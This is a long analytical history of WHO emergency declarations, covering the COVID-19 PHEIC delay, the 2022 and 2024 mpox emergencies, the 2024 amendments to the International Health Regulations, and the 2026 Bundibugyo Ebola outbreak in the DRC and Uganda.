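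Jee puts more weight on community transmission in other countries, which she says the committee had been monitoring since the first meeting. Tedros likewise said his main reason for declaring the emergency was what was happening outside China. He was most worried that the virus would reach countries with weak health systems.

The committee did not need to see spread abroad before advising a declaration, because the treaty requires only that such spread be likely. The virus had passed through four generations of transmission in Wuhan, so at least one in Germany or Japan was likely even before it was observed. The new evidence of spread abroad is still the best argument that the committee needed the extra week, since it gave members good reason to be more confident on 30 January.

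### Bad rules, or bad use of them?

The Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, eight days before Tedros declared one. Global Issues' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* (2021) quotes the panel as saying that the time from the first reports in December to the declaration "was too long". The panel acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight and that officials had faced great uncertainty in January.

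In its summary, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021) described the alert system as "too slow — and too meek". It put much of the blame on the International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty it called "a conservative instrument" that held back rapid action. The panel contrasted the treaty's confidentiality and verification procedures with the speed at which news and scientific data now travel.

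A second group, the IHR Review Committee, examined the same events under the treaty's own review procedure. Tedros sent its findings, WHO's *Report of the Review Committee on the Functioning of the International Health* (2021), to the World Health Assembly that same spring. The Review Committee's members rejected the description of the treaty as a conservative instrument. They considered much of it well designed, and thought the bigger problem was that countries had applied it only in part or ignored it, and that WHO had not fully used its powers. They also thought the Emergency Committee should not have to reach consensus, since the Director-General makes the decision.

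The Review Committee's explanation better fits the facts of the week between the meetings. The treaty did not require consensus, proof of transmission abroad or a precise estimate of severity. A declaration was refused on 23 January, but the same rules would have permitted one that evening. Changing the rules would have helped only if the new text had made waiting harder to justify.

The Independent Panel has a stronger case about the weeks before 22 January. Officials were weighing incomplete evidence about a new virus, and the treaty did not require them to assume the worst until they knew more. But under such a requirement, officials would issue strong warnings about many clusters of pneumonia that never became larger outbreaks.

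Lawrence Gostin complained that the panel had failed to "call out bad actors like China", according to PBS. The panel said that it did not aim to assign blame. His criticism matters for the timing because Houssin had blamed the first split on imprecise information from China. If he was right, some of the delay began in Beijing or Wuhan rather than in Geneva. But the imprecise information doesn't excuse all of the delay, because by the second day of the first meeting China had reported the lockdown, the fourth-generation cases and the infections outside Hubei, Wuhan's province.

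### February

Most governments barely reacted when the declaration came, which supports critics of the focus on those eight days. Governments had certainly received it. Tedros reported it to WHO's Executive Board on 3 February, and the next day he told member states that China had 20,471 confirmed cases and that 24 other countries had a total of 176. The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and said that only a minority of countries began a comprehensive response, a few of them before they had found any cases.

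Its first explanation was that most governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it. Its second was that, while nobody could say how bad the disease would be, waiting seemed less disruptive than closing schools and less expensive than buying equipment for an epidemic that might never arrive. None of the five earlier PHEICs had forced most rich countries to disrupt daily life, so European ministers had some reason to expect that this one wouldn't either.

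The way WHO presented the declaration probably made waiting easier. Tedros said that the number of cases outside China was still relatively small, and that China's measures would "reverse the tide". The first of his seven recommendations was that countries should not restrict travel and trade unnecessarily. The committee did state that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them, traced contacts and promoted social distancing, but a busy official could easily have remembered only the reassurance. Toole also faults WHO for opposing travel restrictions, which he thinks might have slowed the spread if countries had imposed them earlier.

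### The word "pandemic"

On 11 March, 41 days after declaring the PHEIC, Tedros said COVID-19 was a pandemic. By then, countries had reported 118,000 cases. The announcement had no legal force, because the treaty did not use the word. WHO had a formal pandemic scale only for influenza, and Ryan had said two days earlier that if this had been influenza, "we would have called a pandemic ages ago".

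Clift (2020) explains in *Coronavirus* that WHO had hesitated for a different reason than in January. In influenza planning, a pandemic traditionally meant that countries would stop trying to contain the virus and turn to limiting the damage, and WHO worried that governments would give up if they heard the word. When Tedros finally used it, he insisted that every country could still change the course of the outbreak and complained of "alarming levels of inaction".

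Within a week of WHO's pandemic announcement, at least 16 countries announced lockdowns of some kind. Britain published a new strategy on 12 March, and President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, mentioning WHO's announcement in passing. Clift says nobody can be sure that the announcement caused any of this, but he finds it hard to believe that it had no effect. Few members of the public knew what a PHEIC was, but they knew the word "pandemic".

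The timing suggests that WHO's use of the word "pandemic" prompted lockdowns, but other events that week could also explain them. Italy had imposed a nationwide lockdown on 9 March, and hospitals in other countries were starting to fill. Of the 16 countries that Clift names, 15 are in Europe and the other is Canada. If WHO's announcement had been the main cause, the first lockdowns would probably have been more widely scattered, so the pattern better fits fear of becoming the next Italy. Clift's list may be incomplete, and the two causes could have worked together, since a prime minister who already wanted to close schools would have found it easier to do so the day after WHO's announcement.

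### If Tedros had declared a week earlier

An earlier declaration would almost certainly have made some things happen sooner. WHO published its response plan on 3 February, four days after declaring the PHEIC, and held a forum on research priorities on 11 and 12 February. Jee treats both as results of the PHEIC, and WHO could presumably have done each about a week earlier. That might have been useful for vaccine research, or for a poor country waiting for test kits.

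If governments were waiting for WHO, a declaration on 22 or 23 January would have brought their responses forward by about a week, which is valuable when an outbreak is growing so quickly. But the events of February suggest that most governments were waiting until they saw patients in their own hospitals, and those governments would have ignored an earlier declaration too. It would also have rested on a few hundred confirmed cases instead of nearly 8,000, so sceptical ministers would have found it even easier to dismiss.

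According to the Independent Panel, the countries that acted early fared much better. An extra week might have mattered for some of them, but many of those in East and South-East Asia had rebuilt their emergency systems after SARS in 2003 and were watching Wuhan closely without prompting from the WHO. They probably needed a declaration least.

Clift asks whether WHO might have prompted earlier action by announcing a pandemic sooner, given how fast the virus was spreading from late February. That seems more plausible than a large effect from a PHEIC in the third week of January, since by late February more governments had seen cases at home and some may have needed little prompting to act. But the evidence that would have made the announcement persuasive was also giving governments reason to act without it, so it is hard to say how many days WHO could have gained.

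The late decision and the weak response were therefore separate failures. Tedros and his committee took at least eight days longer than the treaty required, mostly because they wanted more certainty and agreement than it called for. Most governments then took about five times as long to act on the declaration, though all of them had received it. A quicker committee would have prevented the first delay but, in most countries, would probably have barely shortened the second.

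## Mpox and the 2024 amendments, 2021 to 2025

On 23 July 2022 Tedros declared a PHEIC over mpox, although nine of the fifteen members of his mpox committee had opposed it two days earlier. When his COVID-19 committee split evenly in January 2020, he had waited a week for more agreement. The rules for declaring an emergency were the same both times. By 2022 governments had begun to rewrite them, and in June 2024 they agreed on a new level of alarm above the PHEIC. They rejected a level below the PHEIC, which expert panels had been requesting since 2015.

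### Eleven to three, then nine to six

Mpox, which WHO called monkeypox until late 2022, is a relative of smallpox that spreads mainly through close contact and causes a painful rash. It had infected people in West and Central Africa for decades. In May 2022 doctors began finding it in countries that had never reported it, mostly among men who have sex with men. On 11 May WHO started posting alerts on a secure website for governments, and Tedros convened the Emergency Committee on 23 June.

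By then 47 countries had reported 3,040 cases and one death, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee regarding the multi-country* (2022). The committee found many aspects of the outbreak unusual and said the response needed international collaboration. It "unanimously acknowledged the emergency nature of the event", but advised against a PHEIC. Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, complained that the report did not make clear how much each issue had affected the decision (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO Emergency Committee not recommending that the ongoing monkeypox*). Mullen and colleagues had made much the same complaint about earlier committees.

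The June committee did, however, list developments that would each be enough to prompt a new assessment, though none would lead automatically to a declaration. They included faster growth in cases over the next 21 days, significant spread to more countries, cases among sex workers, more cases among pregnant women or children, more severe illness, and worrying changes in the virus's genome.

Tedros reconvened the committee on 21 July, when the count had reached 14,533 cases in 72 countries, with five deaths. WHO reports that two of the nine conditions had changed significantly: more countries had found their first cases, and case numbers had risen in parts of West and Central Africa. Overall, cases were growing slightly faster, and the illness was about as severe as before.

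The members who wanted a declaration said the outbreak met all three parts of the definition. They worried that the virus would become permanently established around the world, and they expected a PHEIC to bring political commitment, money and fairer access to vaccines. Their opponents replied that WHO's global risk rating had not changed since June, that the disease was usually mild, and that cases were levelling off in some countries. They also feared that a declaration would stigmatise gay and bisexual men, especially where homosexuality is a crime, and create demand for scarce vaccine among people who did not need it.

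Both sides therefore weighed the effects of declaring an emergency, as the Kivu committee had done. But this time WHO published both sides' arguments, so readers could see which ones concerned the treaty's definition. The opponents did not say in the published arguments which of the three conditions the outbreak failed to meet.

Two days later, with more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, Tedros declared the emergency. At a press conference that afternoon (WHO, 2022), he explained that the committee does not formally vote, but that the chair asks each member's view. In June, eleven members had been against a PHEIC and three in favour. In July, nine were against and six in favour, which he called very close, and he said he had acted as a "tie-breaker".

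The World Economic Forum's *Monkeypox* (2022) describes this as the first time a Director-General had "side-stepped his advisers" to declare an emergency. Michael Ryan told reporters that Tedros was not going against the committee, because it had reached no consensus. Ryan was right that the committee's formal report gave no recommendation either way, but its members had split nine to six against a declaration. The declaration was still lawful, because the committee only advises. The better objection is that nobody outside WHO could have predicted how Tedros would respond to a divided committee, since an even split had led to a delay in 2020 and a majority against had led to a declaration in 2022. Tedros said the episode showed that the regulations needed to be "sharpened".

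The decision delay was 73 days, counted from the first alert on 11 May. Reported cases grew more than fivefold in the 30 days between the June refusal and the declaration. It is unclear what an earlier declaration would have achieved. It would not have supplied much vaccine by itself, because only about a million of the 16.4 million doses of the main vaccine that WHO knew of were ready to use, and WHO could only ask governments with stocks to share them. New cases peaked in August, after many men at risk had changed their behaviour and several rich countries had begun vaccinating. Tedros ended the emergency on 11 May 2023, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*.

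### Africa's own alarm

Mpox kept spreading in Africa after the global emergency ended. A new strain, which researchers identified in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) in 2023, reached Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda in the summer of 2024. None of the four had reported mpox before. By mid-August the DRC had reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths that year, more cases than in all of 2023.

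On 13 August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a "public health emergency of continental security". It was the agency's first use of a power African governments had given it in 2022. As at WHO, the Director-General, then Jean Kaseya, makes the declaration after consulting outside experts. The power is separate from the International Health Regulations and covers the African Union's 55 members. A declaration does not oblige member states to close borders or open clinics, but it gives the agency a basis for coordinating the response, raising money and negotiating for vaccine. Kaseya said Africa needed about 10 million doses and had access to about 200,000.

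Tedros declared WHO's second mpox PHEIC the next day, this time on his committee's unanimous advice. Africa CDC's declaration probably did not prompt his, since he had announced a week earlier that he would convene the committee. Its one-day lead also made little practical difference. A continental declaration could matter more in an outbreak like the one in Kivu, where WHO declined for nine months to declare an emergency. But Africa CDC answers to many of the governments that would lose trade and tourists, so it might have held back too.

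WHO's committee still unanimously supported continuing the emergency when it met in June 2025 (WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025)). Tedros ended it on 5 September 2025, after cases fell in the worst-affected countries. Africa CDC kept its own emergency in force, so for a time African health ministers had conflicting official answers on whether mpox was an emergency.

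### A level below the PHEIC

The COVID-19 committee had twice asked for an intermediate alert, and by 2021 people were discussing a "traffic-light" system in which amber would warn of a dangerous outbreak and red would mean a PHEIC. The IHR Review Committee that examined the COVID-19 response suggested a World Alert and Response Notice for events that fell short of a PHEIC. The United States included an intermediate alert in the amendments it submitted in January 2022. That May, the World Health Assembly opened the treaty to wider revision, and governments proposed more than 300 changes.

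WHO's *Reference document* (2023) sets the proposals beside the comments of a new Review Committee, without saying which governments wrote them. Several would have created a graded alert:

| Proposed alert | Who would issue it | For what kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate public health alert | The Director-General, who could consult the Emergency Committee | One that needs more international awareness and perhaps an international response |
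| World Alert and Response Notice | The Director-General, who could consult the Emergency Committee | One that needs more international awareness and preparation |
| Potential PHEIC | The Director-General, on the committee's advice | One that could develop into a PHEIC |
| Regional emergency | The Director-General or, in other versions, the head of a WHO region | One that mainly concerns a single region |

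The Review Committee accepted that an intermediate alert would give the Director-General another way to draw attention to an outbreak, but it doubted that governments would respond. It found only limited or mixed evidence from graded alerts in other fields, citing a 2021 *Lancet* article on the problems of traffic-light systems, co-written by Alexandra Phelan, one of the lawyers who had criticised the Kivu refusals. It thought the public might struggle to understand a level between a risk and an emergency. A "potential PHEIC" also seemed redundant, because the definition of a PHEIC already covers events that only potentially require a coordinated response. And WHO had already declared PHEICs for Ebola and Zika, which mainly threatened particular regions.

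The committee also argued that WHO already had an intermediate alert in practice, through its secure website and the news that an Emergency Committee was about to meet. The website is a poor substitute because only officials can read it, so it attracts little public attention. Convening a committee does attract attention, and opponents of a declaration in July 2022 said that the June meeting had already prompted many countries to act. In 2014, however, WHO's staff feared that even a meeting would offend the governments of West Africa. An alert that the Director-General could issue without a meeting might have avoided that problem.

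The idea remained in the negotiations as an "early action alert", for events that did not amount to a PHEIC but on which WHO wanted to make recommendations. Member states rejected it behind closed doors, so their reasons are partly guesswork. A country reporting an outbreak would have faced a public warning earlier and more often, and the treaty would still not have protected it from travel bans. Many developing countries were also negotiating for vaccines and money, and an early warning would not have brought them either. In July 2025, Algeria's health ministry wrote to WHO to accept the amendments and praised a new mechanism for early warning before a PHEIC, but the adopted text contains no such mechanism.

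### The pandemic emergency

What the member states added instead was a "pandemic emergency", a PHEIC that also meets several further conditions. All of them must hold. The wording below comes from the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States to* (2024), which reproduces the amendments:

| Wording | What it means |
|---|---|
| "caused by a communicable disease" | A chemical leak or a radiation accident can be a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. |
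| "wide geographical spread to and within multiple States" | Travellers carrying the disease to many countries are not enough. It must also be spreading inside several of them. |
| "exceeding [...] the capacity of health systems to respond" | Hospitals and clinics in those countries cannot cope. |
| "substantial social and/or economic disruption" | The event is disturbing ordinary life or business, including international travel and trade. |
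| "rapid, equitable and enhanced coordinated international action" | Countries need to act together, share supplies fairly and involve more than their health ministries. |

An event meets each of the conditions on spread, health systems and disruption if it has reached the stated point or is "at high risk of" reaching it. The Director-General can therefore declare a pandemic emergency while hospitals still have empty beds. The text does not specify how high the risk must be, which leaves roughly as much to judgement as the word "extraordinary" does in the definition of a PHEIC.

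The condition on health systems addresses the main complaint about 2009, that WHO's phase 6 measured only how far influenza had spread. A mild disease can overwhelm hospitals if enough people catch it, so hospital capacity is arguably a better guide to the response needed than the share of patients who die. Most hospitals were coping in June 2009, so the influenza pandemic would have met the condition only if Margaret Chan had judged that they were at high risk of being overwhelmed. She would have had to make that judgement with the same poor data on severity.

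The condition on disruption is stranger, because governments cause much of the disruption in an outbreak themselves. A wave of hasty border closures could therefore help an event qualify as a pandemic emergency.

Under the amended regulations, the higher level, a pandemic emergency, has almost no legal effects of its own. WHO must already work to improve access to vaccines and other products once there is a PHEIC, and both levels come with the same kind of non-binding recommendations. The practical consequences depend on a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. An annex is supposed to set the terms on which countries share samples of dangerous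 pathogens and receive these products in return. Negotiators were meant to finish it for the May 2026 Assembly but have not. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

If the agreement takes effect, one announcement by the Director-General will again trigger large deliveries of vaccine, as the declaration of phase 6 did under Europe's sleeping contracts, but this time the announcement would depend partly on whether health systems were under strain.

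### What changed in the procedure, and what did not

The changes to the decision procedure are modest:

- **Article 12.** After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency. Either one should end when the event no longer meets the definition.
- **Article 48.** The Emergency Committee now comes under WHO's general rules for expert panels. As before, it should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state.
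- **Article 49.** The Director-General must send governments the committee's membership and the evidence behind the recommendations, as well as the committee's views. Since the dispute over influenza, WHO had been publishing the names by choice.

The Director-General still decides alone whether and when to convene the committee. The treaty sets no deadline for doing so, has no voting rule, and does not require the committee to explain which conditions an event meets. The 48-hour period for seeking the affected state's agreement also remains. It is still unclear whether the committee must give advice before the Director-General makes a declaration that the state accepts, which mattered in May 2026, when Ebola became the first test of the amended text.

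Governments weakened or dropped most of the proposals that would have forced faster action. One would have given states 72 hours to consult WHO about an event they could not yet assess, but the adopted version says they "should" do so in a timely manner. Others would have given WHO 24 hours to ask a government to verify a report, and the government 48 hours to accept an offer of help. Governments adopted neither deadline. However, WHO now "should", rather than "may", tell other countries what it knows if a government refuses help and the risk is large enough.

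Another proposal, close to what the Independent Panel had wanted after COVID-19, would have directed governments and WHO to exercise precaution with unknown pathogens. It also failed. The Review Committee had been wary of many of these changes. It thought some of the deadlines were unrealistic and that such rules could make the process "punitive" and discourage governments from cooperating. This is a serious argument, since WHO depends on what governments choose to tell it. But without deadlines, hesitant officials in a ministry or at WHO can still delay.

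### Eleven rejections

The World Health Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, in *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). They took effect on 19 September 2025 for most of the parties that had not formally objected. The date was 19 September 2026 for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected an earlier set of amendments in 2022.

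Eleven countries rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said that their parliaments or other domestic bodies had to approve the changes first, and that they would withdraw their rejections afterwards. This was partly because the World Health Assembly had cut the time for objecting from eighteen months to ten in 2022 so that amendments would take effect sooner, and some legislatures could not finish in ten months. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons. Switzerland accepted the amendments with a reservation about the new duty to be able to address misinformation, citing freedom of expression.

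The United States gave the fullest reasons. In a joint statement published by the US health department (HHS), Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the amendments would expand WHO's authority and threaten national control of health policy. They objected to vague wording, to an emphasis on "political issues like solidarity", to possible limits on scientific debate, and to rules that would "compel countries to adopt digital health documents". They also said the amendments did too little to address political influence on WHO, particularly from China.

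The text does not support all of this. It allows health documents in digital or non-digital form. The worry about debate has more basis, because the amendments require countries to build the capacity to address misinformation and disinformation, a provision that also troubled Switzerland. In the accompanying press release, HHS (2025) went further and claimed that WHO could now "order global lockdowns". Experts consulted for *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called that claim "entirely untrue". WHO's recommendations remain non-binding. Two early proposals would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the treaty, which may help explain the suspicion, but the Review Committee advised against the change and governments did not adopt it.

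The complaint about political influence is awkward for a different reason. The amendments the United States proposed in 2022, under the previous administration, would have let WHO act on outside reports without first consulting the government concerned, and let the Director-General declare an emergency without first seeking the affected state's agreement. Those changes would have limited a secretive government's influence more than anything in the adopted text, but they would also have given WHO more independent authority than the amendments Kennedy and Rubio rejected.

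The United States has since left WHO, as HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health and* (2026) announced. The older version of the treaty applies to countries that have rejected the amendments, and it has no "pandemic emergency" category. WHO's recommendations are only advice under either version, so the legal difference is small. The political difference could be larger if those governments pay less attention to WHO's warnings.

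### Would the alarms of 2014 and 2020 have come earlier?

The amended treaty would probably not have changed the date of the 2014 Ebola declaration. Chan's staff advised her against a declaration on 10 June, and she did not convene the committee until August. A Director-General could do the same today. The new "pandemic emergency" level would not prevent such a delay, because a pandemic emergency is by definition a PHEIC and cannot be declared before one. The early action alert would have had a better chance of producing an earlier warning, since some of Chan's advisers might have accepted a milder step in June.

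The amendments would also have changed little in January 2020. The committee failed to agree on 23 January partly because members believed they needed a consensus, and the amended text does not correct that belief. Members who found the choice between a PHEIC and nothing too stark would face the same choice now. A firmer duty to share information would have added little, since WHO alerted governments within a week of learning about Wuhan.

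The amendments might have made a difference after the declaration. Tedros waited another 41 days before calling COVID-19 a pandemic, and during that time he had no formal way to tell governments that the danger had grown. On 28 February, 12 days before he called it a pandemic, WHO raised its global risk assessment to "very high". Under the new definition he could plausibly have declared a pandemic emergency that day, because the virus was spreading within several countries and hospitals in northern Italy were coming under strain. He might even have declared one on 30 January, but that seems unlikely because he was then telling governments that China could still reverse the outbreak.

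Twelve days matter when cases double every few days, provided that governments act on the announcement. Some might have, because voters understand the word "pandemic". But the higher level could also make the PHEIC less effective. Critics of traffic-light systems worry that people will wait for red, and the PHEIC is now the equivalent of amber. In February 2020 it was WHO's highest alarm. A minister who did nothing in a similar month today could point out that WHO had a higher one and had not used it.

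## Ebola in 2026: an early declaration and an epidemic that grew

The amended treaty had its first test eight months after it took effect. On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared a PHEIC over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda, two days after laboratories confirmed the virus and two days before the Emergency Committee met. He was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening a committee. Even so, by the end of July the epidemic was the DRC's largest Ebola outbreak ever, and by the end of November it had killed more than 6,000 people there.

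### Twelve days from alert to declaration

On 5 May WHO learned of an unknown illness that was killing many people, including health workers, in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the DRC's Ituri province. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), the national laboratory in Kinshasa analysed 13 blood samples on 14 May and confirmed Bundibugyo virus in eight of them on 15 May. Bundibugyo is a rare species of Ebola virus that had caused two known outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and the DRC in 2012, and killed 30% to 50% of patients. Also on 15 May, Uganda confirmed the virus in a traveller from the DRC who had died in a Kampala hospital the day before.

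Accounts differ by about a day on some dates. According to WHO (2026), the first patient probably fell ill on 25 April, while *Message of Independent Panel Member Dr. Joanne Liu* (Liu, 2026) dates the first known case, a nurse in Bunia, to 24 April. The same WHO bulletin dates the declaration to 16 May, while allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* quotes Tedros as saying 18 May. WHO's formal statement is dated Sunday 17 May, and Tedros told reporters that week that he had acted early on Sunday.

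That statement, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), lists what he knew. Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in at least three health zones (local health districts). At least four health workers had died. Two travellers from the DRC, with no apparent link to each other, had tested positive in Kampala within 24 hours.

Tedros thought these figures pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. The two travellers were probably the best evidence, because few sick people travel from Ituri to Kampala. Two unconnected patients arriving at about the same time suggested that many more had stayed behind.

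The statement also gave separate reasons for each of the three conditions for a PHEIC. Mullen and colleagues had asked Emergency Committees to do this, and in 2026 a Director-General did it without a committee. His one mistake, made in haste, was to report a confirmed case in Kinshasa, a city of many millions. WHO had to correct the statement the same day when a second test came back negative, but the argument for a declaration did not depend on that patient.

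### What the shortcut saved

Tedros relied on Article 12(2), which covers declarations that the affected states accept. His statement listed the evidence he had considered, including information from the two governments and the risks of international spread. It did not cite the committee's advice, because there was none. This settled in practice that a declaration does not have to wait for the committee's advice, and nobody seems to have challenged him.

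The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, told reporters that its "prime aim was to support the decision" and to decide whether the event was a PHEIC (Anderson, 2026, in *WHO*). The order of those aims is a little uncomfortable, because experts who meet after an announcement know that disagreeing would embarrass WHO in the middle of an outbreak. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been two days earlier, though the facts here were strong enough that the timing probably made no difference.

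Declaring before the committee met saved about two days, assuming the committee would have met on the same date anyway. The formal temporary recommendations still had to wait for the committee's advice and came out on 22 May. Until then, countries had only what WHO called "advice", though its content was much the same. Most of the improvement on 2014 and 2018 came from Tedros's willingness to declare and the consent of the two governments. *Statement by Helen Clark* commended him for declaring before the committee met.

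It was also easy to move fast in this case because Ebola is a familiar danger, laboratories had confirmed it, and it had already crossed a border. If the DRC had objected, the question would have gone to the committee after 48 hours under the treaty. The governments of West Africa might well have objected in 2014, so this faster route might not have been available in the outbreak where WHO was slowest to act.

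Tedros also decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, the higher level that governments created in 2024. WHO gave no reasons, but the most likely one is that the definition requires wide spread to and within several countries, or a high risk of it. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reported no known onward transmission in Uganda as of 22 May and rated the risk to countries outside the region as low. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee reached the same conclusion on 18 August, when the DRC had thousands of cases, so even an epidemic that overwhelms one country may not qualify as a pandemic emergency.

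Anderson's article, published three days after the declaration, described the PHEIC as WHO's second-highest level of alert, and its headline said that the outbreak was not a global pandemic risk. Both points were accurate, and it is unknown whether any government did less because of them.

### Six months of growth

A month after the declaration, WHO (2026) counted 896 confirmed cases in the DRC. By 30 July there were 3,605, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the outbreak had reached five provinces. Thierno Balde, who managed WHO's response, said in late July that "the outbreak remains ahead of us" (Dönmez, *WHO says Ebola outbreak in Congo tops 2,400 cases, nearly 1,000 deaths*, 2026).

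By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, and the virus had reached eight provinces (WHO, 2026). On 18 November Tedros kept the emergency in force. By the end of the month the health ministry had counted 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths, according to *Deaths in Congo’s Ebola outbreak reach 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (Kitsa Musayi, 2026). Among Ebola epidemics, only the West African one of 2014 killed more people.

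Confirmed cases quadrupled in the six weeks to 30 July, but growth then slowed, and they took almost three months from late August to double. The agencies running the response reported 400 to 500 new cases a week in mid-November, in a joint statement published by allAfrica as *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Part of the early rise came from better testing, as the number of laboratories grew from two to more than two dozen. The counts are still incomplete, and in August Africa CDC estimated that the true total might be three times the confirmed one.

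### Why the epidemic grew

*We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (The Independent Panel, 2026) reports that sequencing data indicate the virus had been circulating since mid-February. If so, the detection delay was about eleven weeks, much longer than the 12-day decision delay. WHO's bulletin of late May describes a "four-week detection gap" between the first patient's symptoms and the laboratory result, although the dates it gives for these are 19 days apart. Early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in Ituri, so health workers had little reason to suspect Ebola.

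When laboratories in the region did test for Ebola, their tests missed it. The usual kits test for the Zaire species, which caused the West African and Kivu epidemics, and the widely used GeneXpert machines cannot detect Bundibugyo. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, and Liu says some arrived at the wrong temperature. Ten of the 12 days of decision delay passed before the laboratory had a result. Tedros could legally have declared an emergency over an unidentified illness, but until 15 May he had neither a diagnosis nor a confirmed case abroad.

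Health workers also had no approved vaccine or treatment. By Liu's count, the two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks had produced only 206 cases in total, too few to interest a manufacturer. In May WHO's research lead expected the most promising vaccine candidate to take six to nine months to reach trials. A different candidate, from the University of Oxford, entered human trials on 13 July. In August WHO announced that the DRC would receive 70,000 doses of Ervebo, the vaccine against the Zaire species, in the hope that it gives some protection. Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026) reports that health workers began giving an experimental vaccine to patients' contacts on 30 November, more than six months after the declaration.

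The Kivu epidemic is roughly comparable because it struck the same provinces, also during a conflict. Tedros declared that emergency after 350 days, compared with 12 in 2026. Kivu had 3,317 confirmed cases in almost two years, and the 2026 outbreak passed that number in about eleven weeks. Responders in Kivu had a vaccine from early on and knew which virus they were fighting. These advantages apparently outweighed the later declaration, so the comparison doesn't show that late declarations work better.

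Conflict made each of the other problems worse. Fighting in Ituri had displaced more than 100,000 people in the months before the outbreak. Five days after the declaration, someone burned down a treatment centre and dozens of patients fled. Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026) reports that heavy fighting in late November trapped health workers in a maternity ward for over 24 hours, and that WHO temporarily moved its Ebola team away from the Mongbwalu area.

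It also kept contact tracers from people they needed to find. On 21 May they were reaching only 21% of the contacts they had listed. By November they were reaching 81.6%, but The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026) quotes Jean Kaseya of Africa CDC as saying that more than 80% of new cases were in people who had not been listed as contacts.

Funding is harder to judge. By 23 August donors had pledged US$1.3 billion, more than twice the response plan's US$518 million cost, but the tracker run by WHO and Africa CDC showed that only US$333 million had been paid out. Research had received more than its whole budget, while patient care had received about US$750,000 of the US$66.5 million it needed. The patient care figure is probably too low, because the tracker misses some funds and responders were already running treatment centres. But the Independent Panel also heard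 of unpaid health workers, and the agencies said in November that late pay was still slowing the response.

The United States had withdrawn from WHO before the outbreak, stopped funding it and closed its own dedicated Ebola laboratory. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that WHO supports national surveillance but does not replace it. Asked repeatedly whether American cuts had delayed detection, Tedros would not say that they had, and pointed out that laboratories had been using the wrong kind of test. His answer was fair because, although better-funded surveillance might have detected the deaths in Mongbwalu earlier, nobody has published evidence that a programme the United States cut would have done so.

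The United States still announced more than US$512 million for the response and describes itself as the largest donor. None of that money appears in the shared tracker, so other donors can't easily see which gaps it fills. The United States also banned citizens of the DRC and Uganda from entering, although WHO advised against such restrictions.

A faster declaration could have done little about most of this. It would not have ended the fighting or supplied a vaccine that nobody had made. Eleven days after the declaration, Liu, who welcomed Tedros's speed, said, "The alarm rang faster. The house is still burning." A faster declaration might, however, have brought forward donations and vaccine trials by a few days.

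### Uganda, and the towns where transmission slowed

Uganda faced the same virus under the same declaration, also without a vaccine, and confirmed 20 cases and two deaths. On 28 July it announced that it had interrupted local transmission, and it then completed the required monitoring period, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists.

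Ugandan health workers had far fewer patients at the start. By 18 May they had identified 127 contacts of their two confirmed patients. Tracers in Ituri had listed 1,603 contacts by 21 May, when the DRC had more than 800 confirmed and suspected cases. That was about two contacts per case. Uganda also had recent experience with another Ebola species, activated regional emergency centres, and postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw two million people. It was also somewhat lucky, because its first patient spent three days in a private hospital and died before anyone confirmed the virus.

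So isolation, contact tracing and safe burials can stop Bundibugyo without a vaccine, at least when health workers find it early. Kenya had nine cases and Nigeria one, and neither was finding new ones by mid-November, which supports this conclusion. But Uganda had fewer initial infections than eastern DRC, no war in the affected area and a stronger health service, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. It also can't be used to judge the value of the early declaration, because both countries received it on the same day.

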